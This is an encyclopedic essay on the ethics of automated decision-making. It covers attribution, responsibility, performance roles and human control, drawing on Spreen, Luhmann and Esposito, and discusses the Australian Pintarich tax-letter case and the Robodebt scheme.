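# Attribution of decisions, performance roles and human control in the ethics of automated systems

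## Four questions about handing a human task to a machine

The ethics of automation concerns what changes, morally and socially, when a machine takes over work that a person used to do. Some of this work is physical, such as driving. Much of it is judgment, such as deciding whether a claimant should receive a pension or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Philosophers mostly ask who deserves blame when an automated system does harm, while lawyers ask who must pay for it. Sociologists have been more interested in how the machine affects the occupations and organisations around it.

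*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, by the sociologist Dierk Spreen (2023), brings several of these concerns together. The article is about the military, but it begins with passengers on a train who are working, making phone calls, watching films or sitting in the bistro car. Spreen imagines a sensor-based algorithm, connected by satellite, replacing the driver. Nothing changes for the passengers, even when the train stops in open country. They would grumble about the railway company in either case, and a human driver cannot rule out stuck doors, failed air conditioning or an accident. Spreen then asks what the problem with automation is if the people it serves cannot tell the difference.

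Part of his answer is that passengers must be able to address a claim to someone when a stop delays or injures them. Spreen first calls this the problem of accountability and later speaks of attributability. Attribution is the wider notion. It means treating an outcome as the act or decision of a particular person, organisation or machine, and people usually have to settle that before they can demand an answer from anyone. Another worry is that the driver has lost a place in society, which Spreen calls a performance role, as well as a task. He also asks whether machines are becoming functionally equivalent to people, and whether people can still control systems whose output they cannot predict with certainty.

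Spreen remarks that these problems refer to one another, but they can have different answers in the same case. The algorithm might keep to the timetable as well as the best drivers for ten years and then close a door on a passenger's arm. If the railway blames the software supplier, the supplier blames a faulty sensor, and their contract does not assign responsibility, nobody answers for the injury even though the machine has matched the driver's results. Alternatively, the railway might pay every claim promptly for a train that runs worse than before. It could also keep a uniformed driver in the cab with a disconnected brake lever, which would preserve the role but remove the control. Losing a role is not always bad, either. Spreen's military example is a soldier whom a machine replaces at the front line, and who is no longer in immediate danger.

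### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Suppose a scientist is carrying a glass tube of toxic material through a laboratory when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that led to the deaths. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that she would be a fitting target of blame (or of praise, had the outcome been good). Whether anyone should punish her, and how severely, is a separate question.

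The example comes from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, in Smuha (2025), a chapter that also describes role responsibility. The scientist's job gives her a duty to seal the room and check the tubes for cracks, whether or not anything ever breaks. Accountability, the duty to explain an outcome and answer for its errors, also comes with a social role. Spreen draws here on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who published a theory of automation in public administration in 1966. Luhmann held that every contribution to settling an uncertain matter, including a machine's, carries some responsibility, but that accountability for errors falls to social roles, usually several at once. Responsibility in his sense is much weaker than moral responsibility and implies no blame.

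Legal responsibility, or liability, is different again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility*, legal analyses meet a need to assess liability and compensate people who have been harmed. The law may require the laboratory's owner to pay the families even if the scientist merely stumbled and nobody deserves blame. It may also offer no remedy against someone who behaved badly.

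Moral responsibility usually requires control and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), control requires that the person had some influence on the outcome and acted freely, and knowledge requires that the person could consider the likely consequences.

How much control must a person have to be responsible, and when? The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow hold that a person must still be able to influence a process after starting it. If they are right, a learning system that nobody can steer may produce a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions. The chapter in Smuha rejects their requirement with the case of a driver who knows that he has epilepsy. A few minutes into a journey he has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures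 a cyclist. The chapter treats him as responsible because he knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive. The example is convincing that he didn't need control at the moment of the crash. But he did control whether to get into the car, so it doesn't show that a person can be responsible without having had any control. His responsibility then depends largely on what he knew when he chose to drive. The chapter allows that a gap may exist where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

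The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates disputes about knowledge from those about control. One dispute is whether a person must be aware that an act is wrong to deserve blame for it, or whether it is enough that she could have become aware. In everyday practice, people can be blamed even if they did not know. A driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. It is much less clear what people have a duty to know about a new technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, as an experiment. It spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is open to question, because even specialists had little experience of worms at the time, but a programmer today would not be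 excused on the same grounds.

An automated system can cause harm, but according to the chapter in Smuha, it makes little sense at present to call one morally responsible, because blame is pointless unless it can affect its target. Even being able to be affected would not be enough. Dogs feel pain, but people do not hold a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

Another, more ordinary difficulty arises when several people are responsible and it is hard to say how much responsibility each has. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers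 call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one would be responsible.

### The doctor and the patient

A doctor who examines, diagnoses and prescribes has a performance role (in German, *Leistungsrolle*), which means providing the service in a social field. The patient, who describes symptoms, accepts or refuses treatment, and takes the medicine, has the matching public role (*Publikumsrolle*) of receiving it. In *Soziale Arbeit in der modernen Gesellschaft*, the sociologist Rudolf Stichweh describes people in performance roles as producing the operations that make up a field, such as politics or sport, and people in public roles as the audience that accompanies them.

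The two roles developed together. In an earlier chapter in *Differenzierung und Verselbständigung* (Mayntz, Rosewitz and colleagues, 1988), Stichweh contrasts medicine at a princely court with medicine in a hospital. Court physicians treated a patient whose rank shaped the whole relationship. Hospital doctors treated large numbers of people of humble origin, had no rank to defer to, and could sort cases by medical difficulty. "Patient" became a role anyone could occupy, and the doctor became a specialist in treating whoever occupied it.

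If the roles depend on each other in this way, replacing the doctor may change what it means to be a patient. Stichweh observes that in medicine, law, education and religion, the central work takes place in encounters between a few professionals and a few clients. These professions also discourage clients from shopping around, which customers in a market do freely. Someone who types her symptoms into a program can try another program a minute later. She receives something like a diagnosis, but she may be closer to a customer than to a patient in Stichweh's sense.

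Spreen worries that people will increasingly take part in society only as members of its public, such as passengers or claimants, and not in performance roles. Lost wages are one reason for concern, and Stichweh's chapter gives another. He argues that modern societies expect each person to manage at least two performance roles, one at work and one in intimate relationships, where each partner both gives and receives. People who lack either role also become harder to include through public roles. On this view, a generous income for displaced drivers would leave part of the problem unsolved.

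Spreen doubts that machines will displace people completely. He argues that someone eventually has to understand a machine's output, and he expects people and machines to divide the work. This argument defends the doctor's role less well than it seems to, because the person who understands the output could be the patient.

### Equivalent at which task?

Functional equivalence means that two different things solve the same specified problem equally well. Spreen stresses that it concerns specific tasks and does not imply that the things are similar in kind. He mentions trust and mistrust, which are opposites, but which Luhmann regarded as functionally equivalent because either lets a person act without first examining everything. Anyone who calls a machine equivalent to a doctor therefore has to specify the task and a standard for doing it well.

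In the train example, the algorithm and the driver may perform equally well if the task is to carry passengers between two stations on time. If the task includes leading two hundred people out of a smoke-filled tunnel, the algorithm has no way of doing that. In medicine, a machine could excel at finding a fracture on an X-ray but be of little use for the separate task of deciding with a frail patient whether an operation is worth the risk.

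Many disagreements about whether a machine is "as good as" a person are about what the task includes. Anyone who counts answering for mistakes as part of a driver's job will deny that the algorithm is equivalent, even if it is always on time. Spreen, following Luhmann, instead compares the organisation's decisions with and without the machine. They should be the same, and the organisation continues to answer for its errors. This seems reasonable as long as some office accepts complaints and has the power to correct mistakes, but the machine's accuracy is not evidence that such an office exists.

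### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Control depends on where a person stands in relation to the system. On the driverless train, a member of staff might confirm each departure before it happens. A controller in an operations centre might watch forty trains at once, with an emergency brake within reach. A planner might only set the timetable, the top speed and the conditions under which a train must stop, and never see an individual journey. Engineers often call these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", though the last term understates the role of the planner, whose choices govern every run.

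A person who approves each output has a veto over everything the system does. Spreen imagines an officer in a command vehicle whose screen shows "80 per cent probability of enemy military vehicle", but the vehicle might be carrying refugees. The officer can say yes or no, or send a drone for another look, but time is short and an enemy may be watching too. The chapter in Smuha has a similar case, in which a soldier far from the war zone gives a drone a description of a terror suspect. The drone searches, the soldier assesses what it has found and gives the order to fire, and the wrong person dies because of a manufacturing defect. The chapter suggests that most people would hold the soldier responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol, since the information behind his decision came from the drone.

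With monitoring, by contrast, the system carries on unless someone stops it, so the person has to notice when something is wrong. One operator of the Therac-25 testified that she had grown used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, missed that the machine was set to overdose a patient. People can also trust a system too much. The tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it is called automation bias. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object, because they assumed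 that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* information they lacked.

Someone who only sets goals and limits has to do all the controlling in advance. Spreen describes one technical method, in which a stricter algorithm, built on a mathematical model, surrounds a neural network like a cage. Programmers can also build in rules, such as a military's rules of engagement, if someone can write them out as a list of instructions. The limits don't cover anything that nobody thought to write down. The people who design such systems rarely see how the resulting decisions affect anyone, and the effects may come years later. Much as with the driver with epilepsy, whether they deserve blame depends largely on what they could have foreseen before they started the system.

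## The pension calculated by machine: Luhmann's argument from equal results

Officials in a pension office apply rules that other people wrote in advance to thousands of claimants whom those people never met. By the 1960s, German authorities were using large computers for high-volume work such as taxes and pensions, and lawyers were arguing about whether officials could hand their decisions to a machine.

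Niklas Luhmann, a former civil servant, came to the subject when someone suggested that the research institute in Speyer, where he worked, should find out whether the computers paid for themselves. That person suspected that they did not. The resulting book, *Recht und Automation in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Luhmann 1966), leaves costs to the eleventh of its twelve chapters. Most of the others deal with how an administration makes decisions, what counts as a mistake and who has to answer for one.

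Luhmann's way of comparing people with machines is easiest to see in a lecture that the Niklas Luhmann-Archiv dates to the same year and that also appears in the posthumous collection *Reform und Beratung* (Luhmann, 2020). Braces, buttons, safety pins and belts are very different objects, but they can be compared as ways to keep trousers up. Luhmann likewise compared brains and computers by what they do with information. Both narrow a range of possibilities to a few or only one. The brain takes in a great deal at once but thinks slowly. The computers of the day took in data through one or a few channels but could add a column of figures as high as the Eiffel Tower in less than a second.

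### What the office owes the pensioner

The argument starts from the rules that officials already apply, many of which are conditional programmes of the form "if the facts are such and such, then decide so". A clerk who applies such a rule is not free to reach whatever conclusion she likes. According to the passages that Spreen quotes from the 1966 book, if she and a computer start from the same rules and facts, it makes no difference to the conclusion which of them draws it, because premises and conclusion stand in a fixed relation. The pensioner has a claim to money, not to "an action of a human brain", so he has no reason to care who or what worked out the sum as long as it is correct.

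In an invented example, a statute grants a pension to anyone with at least 15 years of contributions. The pension is 1.5 per cent of the person's average monthly wage for each year of contributions, reduced by 0.3 per cent for each month they retire before 65. Mrs Keller contributed for 40 years, earned 1,000 marks a month on average and retires ten months early. The clerk checks that she has her 15 years, multiplies 1.5 per cent by 40 and gets 60 per cent of her wage, or 600 marks. He deducts 3 per cent of that, 18 marks, and awards her 582. The computer goes through the same operations and prints the same figure. Luhmann explained in the lecture that the programmer's task is difficult because a person can think a statute through in any order, but a program has to break it into simple steps, one after another.

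Suppose that five years of contributions are missing from Mrs Keller's file. Clerk and computer both award the same wrong amount, 509.25 marks, which is almost 73 too little. But a good clerk might notice the gap in the middle of her working life and telephone her. If the rules demand an original certificate for the missing years and her employer's archive has burned down, the clerk might even accept a photocopy. Grothe-Hammer points out in *Die De-Organisation von Organisation* that people in organisations often depart from if-then rules, and that the organisation often benefits when they do. "The same premises" is therefore a bigger assumption than it looks, because a clerk has some say in what the premises are.

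Luhmann accepted that both machines and clerks could get the sum wrong. He argued that automation needs no special law or ethics if the office reaches the decisions it would have reached by hand and has a general procedure for dealing with errors. In his words, an organisation can "ethically and legally neutralise" automation, which means arranging the work so that it makes no moral or legal difference whether a person or a machine did a particular part of it. An office loses this neutrality if it tells Mrs Keller that it cannot change what the computer has calculated. Luhmann rejected such replies, writing that automation is no more an excuse than human failure.

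Luhmann also considered who had made the decision to set the pension at 582 marks. In 1959 the lawyer Karl Zeidler had divided automated decisions into a legal part and a technical part, and classed the technical part as a kind of manufactured product. According to Guckelberger, in *E-Government*, Luhmann and another lawyer, Hans Peter Bull, rejected this division and attributed the machine's decision to the administration because of the earlier programming.

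Luhmann's distinction between responsibility (*Verantwortung*) and accountability (*Verantwortlichkeit*) explains how a machine can contribute to a decision without having to answer for it. Before the calculation, nobody knows what Mrs Keller will receive. Afterwards, the cashier accepts the figure of 582 marks without recalculating it. Luhmann called this the absorption of uncertainty. The machine shares the responsibility because others build on its result, but accountability stays with people such as the programmer, the head of department or the official who handles objections. Without accountability, Luhmann wrote, "everyone could act as he pleases".

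Spreading accountability over several roles is difficult once the machine is running. Luhmann observed that simplifying each step of a decision makes the whole system more complicated to plan. A clerk who misreads the rule on early retirement may underpay the few dozen people whose files she handles, but a programmer who misreads it underpays every early retiree in the country, and the clerk who posts the letters may be unable to tell. Luhmann described lawyers as used to deciding problems one at a time and after the event, while the planners of computer systems had to think ten years ahead. An objections office staffed by such lawyers could correct Mrs Keller's award and leave the error in the programme.

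### A clause that calls for discretion

Parliament now amends the invented statute so that the office may waive the deduction for early retirement, in whole or in part, in cases of particular hardship. Mrs Keller stopped work ten months early to nurse her dying husband. Three clerks reach different results in her case, and all three may have acted within the law. One waives the whole deduction and awards 600 marks, another waives half and awards 591, and the third notes that she has savings and leaves the figure at 582.

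The rule and the facts together no longer fix a single conclusion, so the claim that a brain and a machine must reach the same one has lost its basis. Luhmann illustrated the difficulty in his lecture, though he used the example to show how slowly people think. Anyone can choose at once between a basket of four oranges and a basket of five. But if one basket holds three bananas, five oranges and six apples, and the other holds seven bananas, three oranges and two apples, a person has to declare that she loves bananas above all else or look up the prices. Prices turn the choice into a sum, but only after someone has decided that price is what matters, and hardship has no equivalent set of prices.

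The pensioner's indifference is also less reasonable than it was. If the clause entitles Mrs Keller to have the office consider her circumstances, the office owes her something besides money. A machine that awarded 591 marks by drawing lots would have hit on a lawful amount without considering anything. (Whether a legal decision requires a mental process is a further question, which Australian judges later faced over a letter from the tax office.)

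The office could restore equal results by writing a stricter rule that waives the whole deduction for anyone who nursed a close relative for at least six months. Clerk and computer would then agree on 600 marks. But a woman who nursed her husband for five months would get no waiver, and neither would a man who nursed his neighbour for a year. Whoever drafted the rule would have exercised the discretion once, for everyone. That might be an improvement, since the three clerks treated the same woman three different ways. But it would still be a change of policy, and the agreement between clerk and computer can't justify the change, because the change produced the agreement.

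Luhmann would not have been persuaded that hardship must always remain a matter for people. In a passage translated in *Luhmann, on Algorithms, in 1966* (Rogowski, 2023), he expected that someone would one day teach a machine to make leaps of logic, and he mentioned work in Pittsburgh on programmes for poorly defined problems. He also thought that the defenders of human judgment were helping their opponents, because whenever they state precisely why a task needs a person, they lay the basis for an equivalent machine programme. Rogowski sees the same competition in AlphaGo, a programme that learned from human play how to beat the best players of the board game Go, who then learned from it.

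This has held up well as a forecast about what machines can do. If a defender of the clerk explains that a person would see that Mrs Keller hardly chose to retire early, a programmer can add a question about caring for relatives. If the defender objects that proud people hide their troubles, the programmer can make the question compulsory. Now the defender doesn't even have to state the reason, because a learning system can extract a pattern from thousands of past hardship decisions. But unlike a system that learns Go from games with a known winner, it would be learning from the three clerks, whose files do not record which of them was right.

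The reply also works only against reasons that describe a performance. Someone might say that Mrs Keller should be able to put her case to a person who can depart from the rule and must answer for a refusal. Making this demand more precise means describing that person's job, and a programme can't meet the demand just by getting the amount right. Luhmann could hardly object, since he himself reserved accountability for roles.

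### Who understands the output?

If the computer prints the award and a machine seals the envelope, Mrs Keller may be the first person to know what the letter says. It is then unclear who told her. In Luhmann's later theory of society, communication requires a piece of information, an utterance that conveys it, and someone who understands the information as conveyed by the utterance. People had usually assumed that whoever made the utterance knew what it said.

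The sociologist Elena Esposito, who builds on Luhmann, noticed early on that computers upset this assumption. Harth and Lorenz (2017) report in *„Hello World“* that she described the computer as both a medium and a machine, because it passes data on and also changes them. The person who enters the data cannot know what text will come out, and a reader can understand that text without asking who meant it. She also called computers the first machines built to produce surprises.

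The pension letter is only mildly surprising, since anyone with the statute and the file could have worked out the figure. A search engine is a better example because its ranking draws on the behaviour of many users and can give a person information that none of them had in mind. Esposito calls this artificial communication and distinguishes it from play with a robotic doll. The child mostly encounters her own projections, whereas the search engine's user encounters what other people have done, in processed form. The algorithm cannot go beyond the possibilities implicit in its data, and it does not complete the communication by itself, because "sooner or later someone has to understand what the computer is saying", in a sentence that Spreen quotes.

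Spreen traces this last point to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and matching Chinese characters to one another using instructions in his own language. People outside pass in questions and get back answers that could have come from a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a programme is not enough for understanding. For Esposito's account, the people outside are at least as important as the man inside, because the exchange succeeds when they make sense of the answers, whether or not he understands them.

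The French sociologist Bruno Latour would object to the privileged place that this gives to human minds. He describes people, animals, things and artefacts in the same terms and counts them all as members of society. An account of Mrs Keller's pension in his manner would trace what difference the clerk, the statute, the punched cards and the computer each made. Harth and Lorenz make a related objection from within Luhmann's own school. They argue that Luhmann's concept of communication seems to assume that only human beings can take part, even though his theory was supposed to have left humanism behind.

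Treating people and things alike is a good way to find out how an error came about. A worn card reader may explain the missing five years better than anything an official did. This approach is less helpful for deciding who should now write to Mrs Keller, explain the mistake and pay the arrears.

Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, two German sociologists of technology, prefer to grade agency. At the lowest level a thing merely brings about a change, at the middle level it can behave otherwise, and at the highest it acts on intentions. The card reader belongs at the bottom and the clerk at the top. Whether learning systems reach the middle level is contested. Grothe-Hammer would exclude them, because at any given moment either the input fixes the output or the algorithm picks at random. Learning may lead the same input to a different output next week, but the new output is just as fixed.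 A determinist would say much the same about the clerk's brain, so this argument cannot settle where people and machines differ. It does show why someone who calls an algorithm's output a "decision" needs to explain what the word means.

### Language models and the organisation behind them

Esposito set out this account before language models could hold a conversation. A chatbot that asks what someone meant, apologises and changes its answer looks much more like a partner who understands than a search engine does. In *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) examine whether her account still holds. They argue from Luhmann's concepts and ran no experiments.

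Their criterion is whether the model can make sense of anything for itself. In Luhmann's theory, a system that does so must distinguish itself from its surroundings and then use that distinction in its own further operations, which he called re-entry. A person does this when she wonders whether a ringing sound is in the room or in her ears. A conventional programme does not, and if it surprises its users, they assume it is broken. The answer is less obvious for a language model, because nobody wrote its rules one by one. Training adjusts it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, and it absorbs patterns from people's communication.

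Zönnchen and colleagues reject the view that such a model only parrots its training text. They cite research in which a model trained on sequences of moves in a board game developed an internal representation of the board. Some models write out their reasoning and interrupt it with questions such as "Is this step correct?" Zönnchen and colleagues regard such a question as the most plausible continuation of the text so far, even though it resembles reflection. They conclude that a model's output gets its sense from users and society. They strongly doubt that a model will ever achieve re-entry, but they don't rule it out.

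That supports Esposito, though it relies on the theory she shares with Zönnchen and colleagues. Someone who thinks understanding means having a good enough internal model will ask what re-entry would add. Zönnchen and colleagues suggest it might look like a model that examines how it generates text and alters the process accordingly, but they propose no measurement that would distinguish this from fluent writing about doing it. A weaker claim is enough for the pension office. If a language model drafts the letter refusing Mrs Keller's hardship request, she will find reasons in it, but she cannot tell from the letter whether the refusal rested on them.

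*When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026) considers what happens when a programme's output goes straight to another programme and no person reads it. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 a poem called "Unhandled Love", written in computer code, which creates an object named love and then crashes. Both chatbots recognised that it would crash. Gemini interpreted this as love breaking out of the limits of software, and ChatGPT as the failure of something the programme had no instructions for handling. When the researchers passed the replies back and forth, the two positions hardened into a "humanist" and a "formalist" role.

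The article suggests that programmes that repeatedly respond to one another's outputs might form stable expectations, and that such relations might count as communication. It presents the exchange as an illustration and explicitly says it is not a test. No systematic attempt was made to repeat the result. People chose and relayed the messages and introduced the sociological vocabulary, so the human reader whom Esposito requires was present throughout.

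Ordinary offices can come closer to removing that reader than the two chatbots did. Suppose that the tax office's programme sends the pension programme a wrong income figure for Mrs Keller. The pension programme cuts her award and notifies the bank's programme, which cancels her overdraft. Nobody reads anything until she tries to pay for her groceries. This satisfies Esposito's condition, since someone understands sooner or later. But the first person to understand is Mrs Keller, who has already been harmed by the error and is badly placed to correct it.

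The argument then depends mainly on Luhmann's second condition, and there is some evidence that people still look for someone to hold responsible. Grothe-Hammer defines a decision as a communication in which people understand that someone has chosen between alternatives. For example, an announcement that a firm has hired one candidate implies that it could have hired another. On this definition, an algorithm that never chooses can still produce a decision if people take its output as one, and they will then want to attribute the choice to somebody. In 2015, when Barack Obama was president, searching Google Maps for a racist phrase led to the White House. The algorithm had learned this from what outsiders typed, and no employee had picked the result, but Google apologised and switched off some of the service's functions.

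In Grothe-Hammer's analysis, people attributed the decision to the organisation even though it had played a much smaller part than when its own staff made such choices. A single case is weak evidence for a general rule. Google had a reputation with its users to protect, whereas a pension office's claimants cannot go elsewhere. The case also shows that the basis for attribution has changed since 1966. Luhmann and Bull could trace the machine's output to instructions that the administration had programmed. An office that buys a trained model for hardship cases has written no such instructions, and even the model's developers may be unable to say what rule it follows.

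Spreen nevertheless thinks that Luhmann's conditions also apply to artificial intelligence, even to weapons, as long as people in definite roles remain accountable. The pension office would then have to answer for its choice to use the model and for how it handles objections. It can answer for how it handles Mrs Keller's objection only if the official who reads it has the file, the time and the power to award her 600 marks.

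## The Australian tax letter: whether a decision needs a mind

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was income tax for four years for which he had filed his returns late, and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The law lets the Commissioner of Taxation do so in certain cases, for example where special circumstances make it "fair and reasonable", and the Commissioner delegates the power to officials because so many people ask. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether anyone had then made a decision on it.

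Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he could pay "it" by February, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered waiving the interest. The trial judge thought both men might be right, because Celantano may have taken "it" to mean the tax while Pintarich took it to mean the whole debt.

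Celantano then keyed some details into a computer system that held hundreds of letter templates. The system produced a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, which went out without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Relying on the letter, the bank lent Pintarich money, and he paid on 30 January.

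In February Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request. In May the office refused most of it and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it explained that it had sent the December letter in error. A year after the first refusal, it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow. It would not waive the rest because he should have known from later account statements that interest was still building up.

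Pintarich argued in court that the office could use its power to waive the interest only once. If it had already done so in December 2014, it had no power to decide the matter again in 2016.

### A conclusion and its expression

All three appeal judges agreed that the natural meaning of the letter was that $839,115.43 would settle both the tax and the interest, but Pintarich still lost, two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an "objective manifestation of that conclusion", meaning an outward act that expresses it. The letter could serve as the outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and nobody else had considered the request. He wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000, and he went on considering the request for months.

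The two requirements came from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry staff, and the applicant's adviser sent in new submissions later that day. The court had to decide whether it was too late for the member to change his mind. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the case tested only the outward act. The majority in *Pintarich* accepted this but saw no reason not to apply the same description to a tax waiver.

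Pintarich's side relied on a case in which two organisations had applied to a local council to hold a beach polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and a court held that it had thereby refused the other, whether or not anyone had thought about the refusal. This is a problem for the view that every decision needs its own mental process, and the majority conceded that their description might not fit every issue. But the council had at least considered the permit it granted, and the refusal followed from that. Celantano had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay, which did not imply waiving the interest.

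During the appeal, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue instead that the letter had created a contract, or that the office was estopped, meaning that it could not go back on a statement he had relied on. He did, but the court refused to let him because he had not raised these arguments at trial, where the office might have brought different evidence. It therefore never ruled on whether the letter could bind the office in either way.

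The majority admitted that the result might seem unfair and that people might find it harder to rely on official letters, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often". The High Court refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Huggins (2018) regards this refusal as a missed opportunity. When senators questioned the tax office's leaders about the case, one leader agreed that the letter did not look good and promised steps to make automated letters reliable.

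### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr accepted that officials usually reach a conclusion and then express it, but he did not think a decision had to be made that way. He asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was doing his job. He had the authority to waive the interest, even if he did not know it, and he meant to send a letter. Pintarich had no warning that the letter was a mistake.

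Kerr imagined that Celantano had dictated a letter, a typist had got it wrong, and he had signed it without checking. The office could hardly deny that this was its decision, and Kerr saw no difference when a computer had produced the wrong text. Judges sometimes issue orders that do not express what they intended, but these are still orders, and the law has a procedure for correcting such slips. This approach has limits, since a dog catcher who sends out a tax demand has decided nothing about anyone's tax, but Celantano had authority over tax matters.

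Kerr also objected that the office agreed its letter expressed a decision about when Pintarich could pay, but disowned the words about interest. He added that the bank, which was not a party to the case, might have lent money because of the letter.

He expected the problem to spread. Government departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, and people became involved only when someone asked for a review. He thought that requiring a mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

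The dissent is most persuasive on the difference between a bad decision and no decision. An official who misunderstands the law or overlooks much of the evidence has still decided something, and the decision often has practical effect until a court sets it aside. The tax office could have argued that Celantano had waived the interest by mistake and that the waiver was invalid, but it argued instead that there had been no decision at all. Kerr thought it would "turn on its head" basic administrative law if an agency could avoid being bound by its own letter because the text did not match what an officer was thinking.

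### Disowning the output, or calling it a judgment

If every decision needs a mental process, an agency makes fewer decisions as it automates more of its work. Taken literally, this requirement means that a pension office whose computer grants a pension without any official looking at the file has decided nothing, and could later take the grant back on that ground. The majority expected an agency to produce evidence before it could disown a letter, but the agency itself holds that evidence. Pintarich had no way to know what Celantano had been thinking when the letter went out.

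The requirement might sometimes protect people, too. Someone who receives an automated demand for money could reply that nobody has decided she owes it.

Dropping the requirement also creates a problem. The Commissioner may waive this kind of interest only when satisfied that certain conditions are met, such as that the waiver would be fair. If the letter was a decision, the office gave up almost $318,000 of the debt shown on Pintarich's November statement without anyone being satisfied that those conditions were met. Another taxpayer with much better reasons for a waiver might have received a correctly worded letter and paid in full. Luhmann's claim that people are owed only the correct result doesn't help here, because waiving interest is discretionary.

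Kerr's position avoids the worst of this, since he holds that a letter can be a decision even if it is poorly considered or unlawful. His view is close to Grothe-Hammer's definition, under which an output is a decision if people understand it as a choice. But somebody still has to get a bad decision set aside. If the error favours the taxpayer, this is up to the agency, which has lawyers and all the files; otherwise it is up to the taxpayer, who may not even know there is an error.

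### Laws that make the output an official's decision

Parliament can prevent disputes like Pintarich's by deeming a computer's output to be an official's decision, which means the law treats it as one whether or not it is one in fact. Kerr gave the example of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decisions stand as those of a government agency. Huggins cites a journalist's July 2017 count of 29 provisions, across 11 agencies, that let computers decide on behalf of officials. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number at 46 by 2024 in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee. Parliament had added the provisions one at a time, and many had no safeguards.

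Deeming settles attribution, so the agency can no longer say that nobody decided, and the person affected has something to challenge. It also provides some accountability, though Brennan and colleagues recommend that each provision make clear which official is legally responsible.

Whether such a provision would have helped Pintarich depends largely on its wording. A law that covers decisions made by a program may not cover a program that an official uses to write a letter about a decision he thinks he is making himself.

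Deeming a program's output to be an official's decision also does not mean that anyone considered the case. Brennan and colleagues imagine a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. As with the hardship clause in Mrs Keller's pension, someone has to judge the individual case. If a program rejects a claim, Parliament can attribute the rejection to the head of the agency, but this gives the claimant's circumstances no more attention. Brennan and colleagues quote a warning from the New South Wales Ombudsman that when automation stops an official from exercising genuine discretion, the system conflicts with the law that granted the discretion, and its outputs are unlawful. Parliament could remove the conflict by changing that law, but a claimant who wanted a person to consider her case would then lose the right to complain that nobody had.

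### Robodebt

Under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, the welfare agency Centrelink claimed that people had received too much in benefits. The agency spread the annual income on a person's tax record evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, a student might earn $26,000 in a café between July and December, lose her job and claim benefits from January to June, reporting her income correctly throughout. Her averaged income is $1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden earnings while she was on benefits. She may need old payslips to clear herself, which could be hard to get if the café has closed.

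Huggins reports that in 2017 a Senate committee criticised a "fundamental lack of procedural fairness" at every stage of the programme. In July 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme had been unlawful. Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sarah Sacher, who both helped write the Senate submission, described the damage in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The scheme affected half a million people, caused great anxiety and in some cases contributed to self-harm, and putting it right cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

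Unlike the tax office, which had disowned its letter, Centrelink stood by its notices and collected on them. Knowing whose decisions they were did not stop the harm, and a law treating each notice as an official's decision would have made the notices harder to resist. The fault was in the rule of averaging incomes, and a clerk applying it by hand would have produced the same kind of false debts, though far fewer.

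The majority's requirement in *Pintarich*, that a person reach a conclusion, has more appeal when applied to Centrelink's debt notices than it has on Pintarich's own facts. If a person had needed to reach a conclusion about each debt, Centrelink could not have sent so many notices so cheaply. But the requirement would not have been enough on its own, because an official with a thousand notices to approve in a morning might conclude every time that the computer was right.

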